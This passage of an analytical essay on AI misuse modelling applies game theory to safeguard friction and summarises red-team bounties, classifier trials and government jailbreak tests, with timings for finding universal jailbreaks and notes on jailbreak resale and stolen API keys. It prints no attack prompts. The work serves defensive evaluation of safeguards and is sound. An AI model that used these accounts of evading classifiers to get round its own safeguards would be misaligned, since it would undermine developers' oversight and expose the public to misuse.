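In *The PPOu Framework*, which presents a method for judging how likely a malicious use is, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn that any observations of behaviour people try to keep secret are subject to selection effects. They add that misusers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to establish. Careless misusers are presumably easier to catch, so the published cases may understate the skill and patience of those who have not been caught.

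Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their sample of 832 accounts also included only those that Anthropic had investigated and banned and that had enough detail to classify.

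A developer also cannot see what a misuser does outside its platform. Anthropic has to rely on outside research to learn what happened to propaganda after it was published. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers combine AI with other tools and sometimes use several AI models at different stages, so each developer may have only part of the record of a single operation.

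Even when no misuse is found, the reason can be unclear. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have deterred misusers, few misusers may have been able to get access, or some may have misused the models without Anthropic noticing.

The reports can therefore show that a type of misuser exists and give some idea of what its members want, but not how many members it has. A developer could estimate that number for common, mild misuse by having people review a random sample of accounts. For rare, serious misuse, it will probably have to try a range of numbers and see whether its decision changes.

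### Why planning for the average attacker fails

Suppose a developer faces three types of misuser, with the illustrative numbers below. The developer can impose any number of hours of friction, meaning extra work for a misuser, and each hour causes legitimate users a total loss of 3 units. A misuser attacks if the value of success, measured in hours of work, exceeds the friction. Any misuser who does the extra work is certain to succeed, and none fears getting caught or has an outside option.

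| Type | Number | Value of success to each | Harm from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranksters | 100 | 5 hours | 1 |
| Fraudsters | 20 | 50 hours | 20 |
| Capable group | 1 | 1,000 hours | 2,000 |

With no friction, everyone attacks, and the total harm is 100 + 400 + 2,000 = 2,500. The attackers' values also happen to total 2,500 hours, so the average across the 121 attackers is 20.7 hours. A developer that planned for 121 copies of this average attacker would impose 21 hours of friction, expecting to deter them all and lose only the 63 units that the friction costs legitimate users.

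| Friction | Who still attacks | Harm | Loss to legitimate users | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Everyone | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 21 hours | Fraudsters and the capable group | 2,400 | 63 | 2,463 |
| 51 hours | The capable group | 2,000 | 153 | 2,153 |
| 1,001 hours | Nobody | 0 | 3,003 | 3,003 |

The actual loss at 21 hours is 2,463, because no real attacker has a value close to the average. The capable group accounts for 40% of the total value, which pulls the average well above what pranksters would spend but not high enough to deter a fraudster. The developer's extra 15 hours achieve nothing, since 6 hours would have kept out the same pranksters for a total loss of 2,418.

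The best of the four levels in the table is 51 hours. Raising it to 1,001 hours would prevent another 2,000 units of harm but take 2,850 more from legitimate users. Exactly 50 hours would be slightly better than 51 if an indifferent fraudster stayed away.

A level of 51 hours is better than 6 hours as long as there are at least seven fraudsters, because the extra friction adds 135 units of loss and each fraudster does 20 units of harm. The developer therefore doesn't need an accurate count of fraudsters. The number of capable groups matters much more, but it is also the hardest number to get from threat reports. With two capable groups, the total loss would be 4,153 at 51 hours and 3,003 at 1,001 hours, so the developer should choose 1,001 hours, the highest level.

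### Bayesian Stackelberg games

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader commits to one strategy knowing only the probability of facing each type of follower. Every type observes the strategy and plays its own best response.

Let *P*(*θ*) be the probability of type *θ*, and let BR(*θ*, *x*) be that type's best response when the leader plays its actions with probabilities *x*. As before, a follower who is indifferent does what suits the leader. The leader chooses *x* to maximise

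Σ<sub>*θ*</sub> *P*(*θ*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *u*(*θ*, *i*, BR(*θ*, *x*)),

where *u* is the leader's payoff from its action *i*, the follower's type and the follower's response. The inner sum is the leader's expected payoff against one type, and the outer sum weights these payoffs by how common the types are. The leader averages over its own payoffs after each type has responded. A developer that plans for the average attacker averages the attackers first and then works out a single response, which is why it goes wrong.

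The leader can extend the earlier method for a single follower, which solved one linear program for each action the follower might take, to several types by solving one for each combination of their actions. In the earlier inspection example, investigators could watch one of two routes each day and stopped every attack on it. Here the routes are the chat app, where the developer loses 4 units from an unwatched attack, and the programming interface, where it loses 2.

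Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of attackers are fraudsters, who value success through the chat app at 4 and through the interface at 2. The rest are spammers, who value the two routes at 1 and 4. If investigators watch the chat app with probability *p*, fraudsters are willing to attack it when 4(1 − *p*) is at least 2*p*, which means *p* is at most 2/3. Spammers are willing to attack it only when 1 − *p* is at least 4*p*, which means *p* is at most 1/5.

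| Fraudsters attack | Spammers attack | Condition on *p* | Best *p* | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Chat app | At most 1/5 | 1/5 | 3.20 |
| Chat app | Interface | From 1/5 to 2/3 | 1/5 | 0.96 |
| Interface | Interface | At least 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Interface | Chat app | Impossible | – | – |

Each row is one linear program, and the developer picks the row with the smallest loss. It should watch the chat app one day in five and the interface on the other four. Spammers still attack the interface because they value it so highly, and investigators stop most of them. If the developer kept the schedule that was best against fraudsters alone, with *p* at 2/3, it would lose 1.33. In practice, it should watch the chat app slightly more than one day in five. At exactly one in five, spammers are indifferent between the two targets, and the loss would jump to 3.2 if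 they all chose the chat app.

### Why the computation becomes hard

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of types. If each type has ten possible responses, two types have 100 combinations and 14 types have 100 trillion. In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) replaced all these linear programs with a single optimisation problem called DOBSS, which became the core of ARMOR, the scheduling program at Los Angeles airport.

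DOBSS gives every possible response *j* of every type *l* a variable *q*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*l*</sup>, which is 1 if the type chooses that response and 0 if it does not. Each type chooses exactly one. Let *C*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>*l*</sup> be the type's payoff when the leader plays *i* and the type plays *j*, and let *a*<sup>*l*</sup> be the highest payoff that the type can get. The central constraint is

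0 ≤ *a*<sup>*l*</sup> − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>*l*</sup>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ (1 − *q*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*l*</sup>)*M*,

where *M* is a very large number. The left side ensures that no response gives the type more than *a*<sup>*l*</sup>. For the chosen response the right side is zero, so that response must give exactly *a*<sup>*l*</sup>, which makes it a best response. For the others the right side is so large that it has no effect.

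The leader's payoff still contains the products *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*l*</sup>, and a linear program cannot contain products of variables. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and add constraints that keep it consistent with the other variables. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software solves such problems by exploring a tree of possible choices and discarding any branch that it can prove is no better than a solution already found.

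With 14 types and ten responses, DOBSS needs only 140 yes-or-no variables. In the worst case the software may have to explore every combination, but it seldom does. Paruchuri and colleagues compared the methods on a game where a robot patrols houses and robbers differ in what they want to steal. With two houses and 14 robber types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1. With three houses, the older method could handle only seven types within a 30-minute limit, while DOBSS solved the game for all 14 in under ten seconds.

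DOBSS, too, exceeded the 30-minute limit on almost every game with seven houses and more than eight types. Modern computers are much faster than those used in 2008, but the underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, also examined whether a leader could settle for an approximately optimal strategy, with mostly negative results.

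The friction example avoids this difficulty because the developer chooses only one number, the level of friction. If three types can each attack or stay away, there are eight possible combinations, but only four can occur here because any friction that deters fraudsters also deters pranksters. Real developers choose several safeguards at once, and different safeguards affect different people. A sensible compromise is to keep the list of types short but merge two types only if they would respond to the available safeguards in the same way.

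Letchford and colleagues obtained better results on a different problem, in which the leader does not know the follower's payoffs. The leader can try a series of strategies and work out where the follower's response changes. Their method assumes that each round brings a new follower, or one who considers only the current round, so no follower misleads the leader on purpose. A developer could use this method to learn how spammers react to small changes in its safeguards, but lowering its defences against a weapons expert to observe the response would be reckless.

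### Sharing, selling and moving elsewhere

The calculations so far treat each misuser as acting alone, but misusers also trade with one another. According to Anthropic, criminals steal API keys and sell them through brokers, and several operations relied on attack software that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. These markets let buyers pursue their own aims using the sellers' skills.

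Sharing jailbreaks can undo the benefit of friction. In the example with three types, requiring 51 hours of work deters every fraudster who has to do it personally. But suppose one person spends 51 hours finding a universal jailbreak and sells it for the equivalent of 30 hours' work. Fraudsters would buy it because success is worth 50 hours' work to them. Two sales would earn the seller the equivalent of 60 hours' work, more than the time spent. If all 20 fraudsters buy it, the total loss is 400 + 2,000 + 153 = 2,553, which is worse than having no safeguards.

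To make the sale unprofitable through friction alone, the developer would have to make the jailbreak take more than 1,000 hours to find, because 20 fraudsters would together pay for up to that much work. It would do better to block the jailbreak before the second sale, or to use safeguards that each buyer must get past separately, such as checks on each account. The capable group is a particular worry because it has already spent its 51 hours and could sell what it found with no further work, although each sale would give the developer another chance to notice.

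Fraud in illegal markets helps the defender. Anthropic found a group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent requests to a different model, while its software stole customers' Anthropic credentials. Buyers who expect to be cheated will pay less, which makes it harder for a seller to recover the cost of finding a jailbreak.

Misusers can also respond to a safeguard by moving the same activity to another system. Criminologists call this displacement. Suppose each fraudster in the example could gain the equivalent of 10 hours' work from an open-weight model. Fraudsters would then leave at 41 hours of friction instead of 51, because staying would gain them only 9 hours (50 − 41), but they would continue committing fraud.

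If each fraudster does 12 units of harm with the other model, the total loss at 41 hours is 240 + 2,000 + 123 = 2,363. This is still lower than the 2,418 the developer could achieve at 6 hours by keeping out only the pranksters. If each does 16 units of harm, the loss at 41 hours rises to 2,443, and driving the fraudsters away is no longer worthwhile. A developer that counted only the harm done through its own system would record a loss of 2,123 in both cases.

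### Misusers who make mistakes

To choose a best response, a misuser must know the payoffs and compare them correctly. Few people do this reliably, and game theorists have developed several models of how they fall short.

In a quantal response model, people choose better options more often, and they make large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability of choosing an action with payoff *U* is proportional to *e*<sup>*λU*</sup>. If *λ* is zero, the person chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the choice approaches a best response.

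This changes the best level of friction. At 51 hours, a fraudster loses only one hour's worth by attacking, so if *λ* is 0.1 per hour (an illustrative value), the probability of attacking is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.1</sup>), or about 47%. With the same rule applied to all three types, the total expected loss at 51 hours is 2,344. The best level is now about 74 hours, where only 8% of fraudsters attack and the total expected loss is 2,255. Friction just above the fraudsters' value was best when they calculated perfectly, but many of them attack at that level when they can make errors.

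A developer could estimate *λ* by measuring how quickly attempts fall as friction rises, though a gradual fall might also mean that some fraudsters value success more than others. Either explanation is a reason to leave a margin.

Cognitive hierarchy models describe people who reason about their opponents only to a limited depth. In the original version, a level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, and a level-*k* player responds to a mix of all the levels below *k*. The modeller usually assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean *τ*. If *τ* is 1.5 (another illustrative value), a level-2 player believes that 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. A misuser at a low level might repeat whatever worked last month without considering that the developer has seen it too.

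Experiments on this question are scarce. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people defend a small simulated network against a learning program for 40 rounds. Half of the players saw forecasts based on a cognitive hierarchy model of the attacker, but the forecasts produced no statistically reliable overall gain in protection. Players were more likely to repeat a position after a successful defence than after a failed one.

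Misusers may have the same habit of repeating what works, but the experiment did not test this, because all the human players were defenders. The players also chose which version of the game to join, and each group was so small that the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. Aref and colleagues class the attacking program as level 0 because it learns only from its own payoffs and has no model of its opponent, but it still improves with practice. A misuser who automates thousands of attempts could likewise be dangerous without thinking strategically.

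### Open-weight models and the limits of safeguards

For a capable misuser, the most important outside option is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or account bans. Its value depends partly on how far such models lag behind the best hosted ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically lagged by around six months to a year. He adds that, on some measurements, two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, are competitive on some tasks.

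These estimates come from general benchmarks, but a misuser cares only about how well a model does their particular task. A scammer who needs fluent messages may lose nothing by using a year-old model. A group that needs the most advanced capabilities has to wait, but perhaps not for long. The modeller should therefore give each type of misuser its own value of *W* and revise it whenever a much better open-weight model appears.

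Rescorla argues that open-weight models make it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He doubts that jailbreaking hosted models will become hard soon, if ever. Even if it did, well-funded attackers could switch to open-weight models. Versions without refusal training are already widely available, and he considers current models capable enough for many harmful purposes. At best, safeguards force these attackers to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. He concludes that governments should focus on limiting the downstream damage from misuse.

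The numbers in the example support him about the capable group. Suppose the group could gain the equivalent of 600 hours' work from an open-weight model and use it to do 1,800 units of harm. The developer could drive the group away with 401 hours of friction, but the total loss would then be 1,203 + 1,800 = 3,003, far more than the 2,153 from imposing 51 hours and letting the group stay.

But safeguards can reduce harm without stopping the most sophisticated users. The 51 hours have no effect on the capable group but still cut the total loss from 2,500 to 2,153 by deterring everyone else. The reduction is only 14% because the capable group does most of the harm. If that group did 200 units of harm instead of 2,000, the same friction would cut the total by about half, from 700 to 353. Rescorla himself calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective", so the disagreement is mostly about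 how much of the harm comes from people who cannot easily get past them or go elsewhere.

That share may be shrinking. Rescorla expects well-funded attackers to be able to exploit open-weight models even without expertise in AI, and the hacktivist in Anthropic's report did alone what would once have needed a team. But the extortion group that tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model evidently did not think an open-weight model was just as good. The trade in stolen keys also suggests that misusers don't see open-weight models as equal substitutes, but this evidence is weaker because a stolen key also provides free computing power and hides the thief's identity.

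## Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards

The examples above assumed that a developer could set friction to an exact number of hours, such as 51 or 1,001. In practice, a developer chooses safeguards and then has to measure how many hours they add, usually by paying people to attack the system and timing them. The models use this measurement as the evasion cost, *c*. A small error in it can matter a great deal because, in the example with three types of misuser, 51 hours of friction deters every fraudster while 49 hours deters none.

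### Why a low success rate can mislead

Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful help sought. A rate of 1% sounds low, but a misuser can keep trying. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the misuser's chance of at least one success is about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

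Real attempts are seldom independent, so the same 1% success rate per attempt can describe very different situations. Suppose one misuser in 100 knows a jailbreak that always works and the others know nothing useful. Then 1% of attempts succeed, but a misuser picked at random has only a 1% chance of succeeding even after 100 tries. Now suppose only one of 100 known jailbreaks works and every misuser tries all of them. The success rate is again 1%, but every misuser succeeds within 100 tries. A developer has to follow the same people over many attempts to tell these cases apart.

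Bans also add to the effort needed. If the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a misuser has only an 18% chance of succeeding with each account. Making 100 attempts takes five accounts, so the measure should include the effort of opening new ones.

A misuser with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once. At three minutes per attempt (an illustrative figure), that takes five hours. Someone who needs eight answers and has to start again for each one will spend about 40 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find and then works within minutes saves time for anyone who needs more than about six answers.

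This is one reason researchers focus on universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give another in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They worry about novices who want help with a long scientific process. A novice can't check the answers, so the help must be reliable and detailed and cover the vast majority of the steps.

### Setting up a test

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure the effort needed to get past its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example covers misuse by people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

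The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. If there are many routes to harm, the experts can pick requests that are unusually easy to get answered or unusually close to legitimate work, since people who fail at these will probably fail at the others. The choice of requests greatly affects the result. In a ten-question test by Sharma and colleagues, only four of the testers' reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

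The developer then recruits a red team. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and running a public bounty to bring in a wider range of people. Contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus that rises with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. Bounty hunters earn money only for results. No contractor should own shares in the developer, because someone who profits from a launch has a reason not to find problems that would delay it.

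Red-teamers should have everything a misuser would have, including the internet, other AI models, a budget and whatever the developer has published about its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also let them work on the requests in any order, which makes the test easier than the real task because a real misuser would need the answers in a particular order. The paper calls such choices conservative, since any error should lead the developer to overestimate the risk.

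Next, the developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer the same model would give without safeguards. The grading rules affect how long the task takes. The most realistic rule is to keep the correct answers secret and penalise wrong submissions heavily, because a misuser who acts on a wrong answer loses time. An easier version also keeps the answers secret but lets red-teamers resubmit every five minutes. In the easiest version, the developer tells red-teamers what information they are looking for. Clymer and colleagues choose the second version, but acknowledge that it stops working well once red-teamers have seen the same requests before and know the answers.

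Account bans make effort harder to measure, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling red-teamers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get a new account, and experts would estimate the time for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If a red-teamer spends 12 hours on jailbreaks and triggers three bans, and a new account takes five hours to get, the recorded effort is 27 hours (again with illustrative numbers).

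Repairs need separate treatment because the developer rarely sees how well they work if red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers, so that the estimate of how well repairs work depends less on a single lucky find.

### Reading an evasion-cost curve

The output for each red-teamer is an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The table gives three illustrative curves for a set of ten requests.

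| Hours spent | Red-teamer A | Red-teamer B | Red-teamer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 7 | 10 | 2 |

A works through the requests one at a time. B makes no progress for 20 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and completes them all. At 40 hours, the average is five completed requests, which matches none of the three. Using that figure would repeat the mistake of planning for the average attacker. Clymer and colleagues instead combine the curves into a probability distribution of the time needed to fulfil each number of requests. The developer can use this distribution to estimate harm, as the next section explains.

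Extending the curves past the end of the test is guesswork. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep testing for as long as the model is on sale, possibly through a permanent bounty.

The estimate should also include the time spent by red-teamers who fail. Suppose ten people each have up to 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. One succeeds after 30 hours, and the other nine use all their time without finding one. If the developer counts only successes, the average time to discovery is 30 hours, but the group spent 930 hours to find one jailbreak. The 930-hour total is a better guide to how often a similar group of misusers would find one, although the 30-hour figure shows what one able or lucky person can do.

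### Anthropic's bounty and public trial

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, trained and tested classifiers using examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screened requests to a Claude model, and another screened the model's answers as it wrote them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and 183 took an active part. They had to find a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report and told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the answers from a model without safeguards.

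None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They derived this from usage logs and calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour at the central estimate, which is less than many skilled professionals would want.

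A more serious weakness is that the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and a classifier that blocks so much ought to be hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The bounty result doesn't apply to this version, because the participants never attacked it.

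Anthropic also ran a public trial in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

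The trial was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned almost at once from an automated grader, which made occasional errors, whether an answer was good enough, while a misuser would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so participants could keep working on the same target. But the trial lasted a week, which is a short time for a determined group, and Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day.

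Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His objection is strong for types of misuser who need only one or two answers, and the nine reports that passed on more than six questions would matter a good deal to them. It is weaker for the novice whom Sharma and colleagues had in mind, who would be stuck at the first missing step. A developer can cover both cases by publishing the whole curve.

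### The 2026 classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's older design against further attacks and compared it with three newer ones. The first uses a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The second saves money by sending everything through a small classifier and only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The third, used in production, replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activations that costs almost nothing to run.

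In this comparison, a high-risk find is a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk finds | Red-team queries | Finds per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
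| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version uses much less computing power than the older design, and this is fairly easy to verify. A developer that had rejected the older design as too expensive could run the production version on every conversation. The refusal rate is also low, at one query in 2,000. The rate of false refusals is lower, because some of the refused queries must have come from real misusers.

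The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 finds on average. Even if the new system were no better, a test of that size would produce one find or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the queries as independent, when one person may send thousands while refining the same idea.

The conditions also changed between tests. The middle two designs protected the same Claude model, while each of the others protected a different one. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria. The larger prize and extra information should have made red-teamers more likely to succeed, which counts in favour of the newer systems. The new questions could have made the task easier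 or harder.

Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on all eight questions, for the older design, and they reported taking 27 hours on average. They found one for the single classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one for the two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer relying on the bounty alone would have concluded that finding a universal jailbreak for this system was not feasible.

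For the production version, the one high-risk find took 30 hours, and the whole red team spent about 1,736 hours. An expert group might plan on about 30 hours, while a developer forecasting what a large, mixed crowd will find should give more weight to the 1,736. Both figures are rough estimates of the effort needed to evade the safeguards because they rest on a single find.

A successful jailbreak may also give the misuser worse help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 32.3% under one of the attacks on the older design and 49% under another. A misuser might therefore spend 27 hours and get a much weaker assistant. In the formula for a misuser's decision, the time spent raises *c*, and the weaker help lowers *V*, the value of success. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying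 on this loss of ability, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that better ones will preserve more of what the model can do.

### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of many leading developers, so its results depend less on any one company's account of itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

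The ten minutes were spent finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, while the later model required a new one. The effort needed to get past safeguards can therefore fall suddenly when somebody publishes a jailbreak, and rise again when the developer blocks it. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice could avoid that work by buying or copying one.

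The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its results varied widely between recent models from different developers. Within a single model, misuse outside biology was often much easier, because developers had built some safeguards only for biological requests. Open-weight models were particularly vulnerable. A modeller therefore needs a separate measure of evasion effort for each model, kind of misuse and type of misuser.

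More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA with the success of attacks on them in a public AI agent security competition, which it ran with Gray Swan AI. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work each developer puts into its defences.

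Results from 2026 show that experts still commonly need only a few hours to get past safeguards, at least for cyber misuse. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May that the institute had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Getting past the safeguards in the product that customers received may therefore take longer than six hours.

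Results were similar for the next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, called a system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

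These times are not directly comparable with the much larger totals from Anthropic's bounties, which run to thousands of hours. The institute reports how long its own specialists took to succeed, while the bounty totals include the hours of everyone who took part, most of whom failed. The systems and the standards for success also differed. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not cover Anthropic's production version, which Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic that December.

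In *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) recalled that attack success rates in 2024 were often close to 100%. He saw signs of progress but thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and that developers had a better chance of repairing each one quickly. If he is right, developers need to measure both how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak and how many hours a misuser can use it before it is repaired.

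### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, so developers also replay a fixed set of known attacks. This lets them compare two versions of a system on equal terms or check that an old fix still works. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes replaying jailbreaks from earlier tests alongside new rounds of automated red-teaming.

A fixed set of test attacks cannot represent an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing how the defence behaves. Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work. Many published defences have failed once testers adapted their attacks to them.

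Anthropic's classifiers show the difference between an automated test and attackers who adapt. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the practical version of the classifiers from 2025 cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some prompts used techniques that were absent from the classifiers' training, so the test was harder than a replay of training examples. Even so, people who could adapt their attacks to a system of the same general design later found 13 high-risk jailbreaks.

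The choice of test prompts can change the result more than the safeguard does. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty against a Claude model with refusal training and no classifiers, and only 14% succeeded. The artificial prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a similar model. Neither rate is a misuser's chance of success, because both depend on how the prompts were chosen. The artificial set contained only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training. The bounty sample included many whose wording had drifted so far from the original question that even a model like that gave a useful answer only 16% of the time.

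The same caution applies to newer figures. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement on OpenAI's own test, and the company also runs classifiers and account monitoring. But a misuser who finds a jailbreak among the 8.5% that still work has a success rate much closer to 100%. To work out an evasion cost, a modeller would need to know how long it takes to find such a jailbreak.

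Developers can also overestimate a safeguard by tuning it to the test. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of different classifiers using the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on their test set, so their results probably overstate a little how well the combinations work. They recommend regular human red-teaming for this reason.

### When a red team finds nothing

A successful red team proves that a weakness exists and that somebody with its skills can find it in the time recorded. Failure is harder to interpret. If testers find weaknesses at a constant average rate, and a test of *H* hours produces none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*H* per hour. For the first Anthropic bounty, the low estimate of 3,242 hours gives an upper limit of roughly one universal jailbreak per 1,080 hours, which doesn't rule out finding one with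 more testing.

The public trial produced one in about 3,700 hours. If that were also the true rate for the bounty, participants would find none in 3,242 hours about 42% of the time. The two trials used different systems and questions, so this is only an illustration, but their results need not conflict.

The limit also applies only to the system as tested. One report in the first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it as a failure of the classifier. A misuser could still exploit such an error, so a developer estimating the effort needed to get past its safeguards should count it for as long as it remains in the product.

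Finally, red-teamers stop when the prize no longer seems worth the work. Suppose a red-teamer values an hour at $50 and sees a 10% chance of winning $15,000. The expected prize is $1,500, so they should be willing to spend up to 30 hours. An extortionist with the same odds and value of time, but hoping for $1.5 million, should be willing to spend up to 3,000 hours. A developer can learn a good deal about hobbyists and small-time fraudsters from a bounty in which everyone gives up after a week. To learn about the extortionist, the developer would have to pay a skilled team to continue for months.

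## Turning measured effort into expected harm

A developer that knows its safeguards add 200 hours to a misuse attempt still has to decide whether that is enough. It clearly is if getting past the safeguards takes far more time than the AI would save, because few misusers will gain by trying. For less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds to the harm people would do without it.

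### How the uplift model works

The model combines two estimates. A *time-cost curve* gives a person's chance of causing the harm after working at it for a given number of hours. A "willingness to pay" distribution describes how long different people would keep going before giving up. The yearly risk is then

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the time-cost curve and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the time people will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, on the assumption that no novice could cause large-scale harm in less.

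The developer calculates this risk for three situations, changing only the time-cost curve. Experts estimate the curve for a world without the assistant. They then use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the curve for an unguarded assistant, which answers every request. The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the unguarded assistant's curve, apparently by mistake, since the two risks would then be equal.

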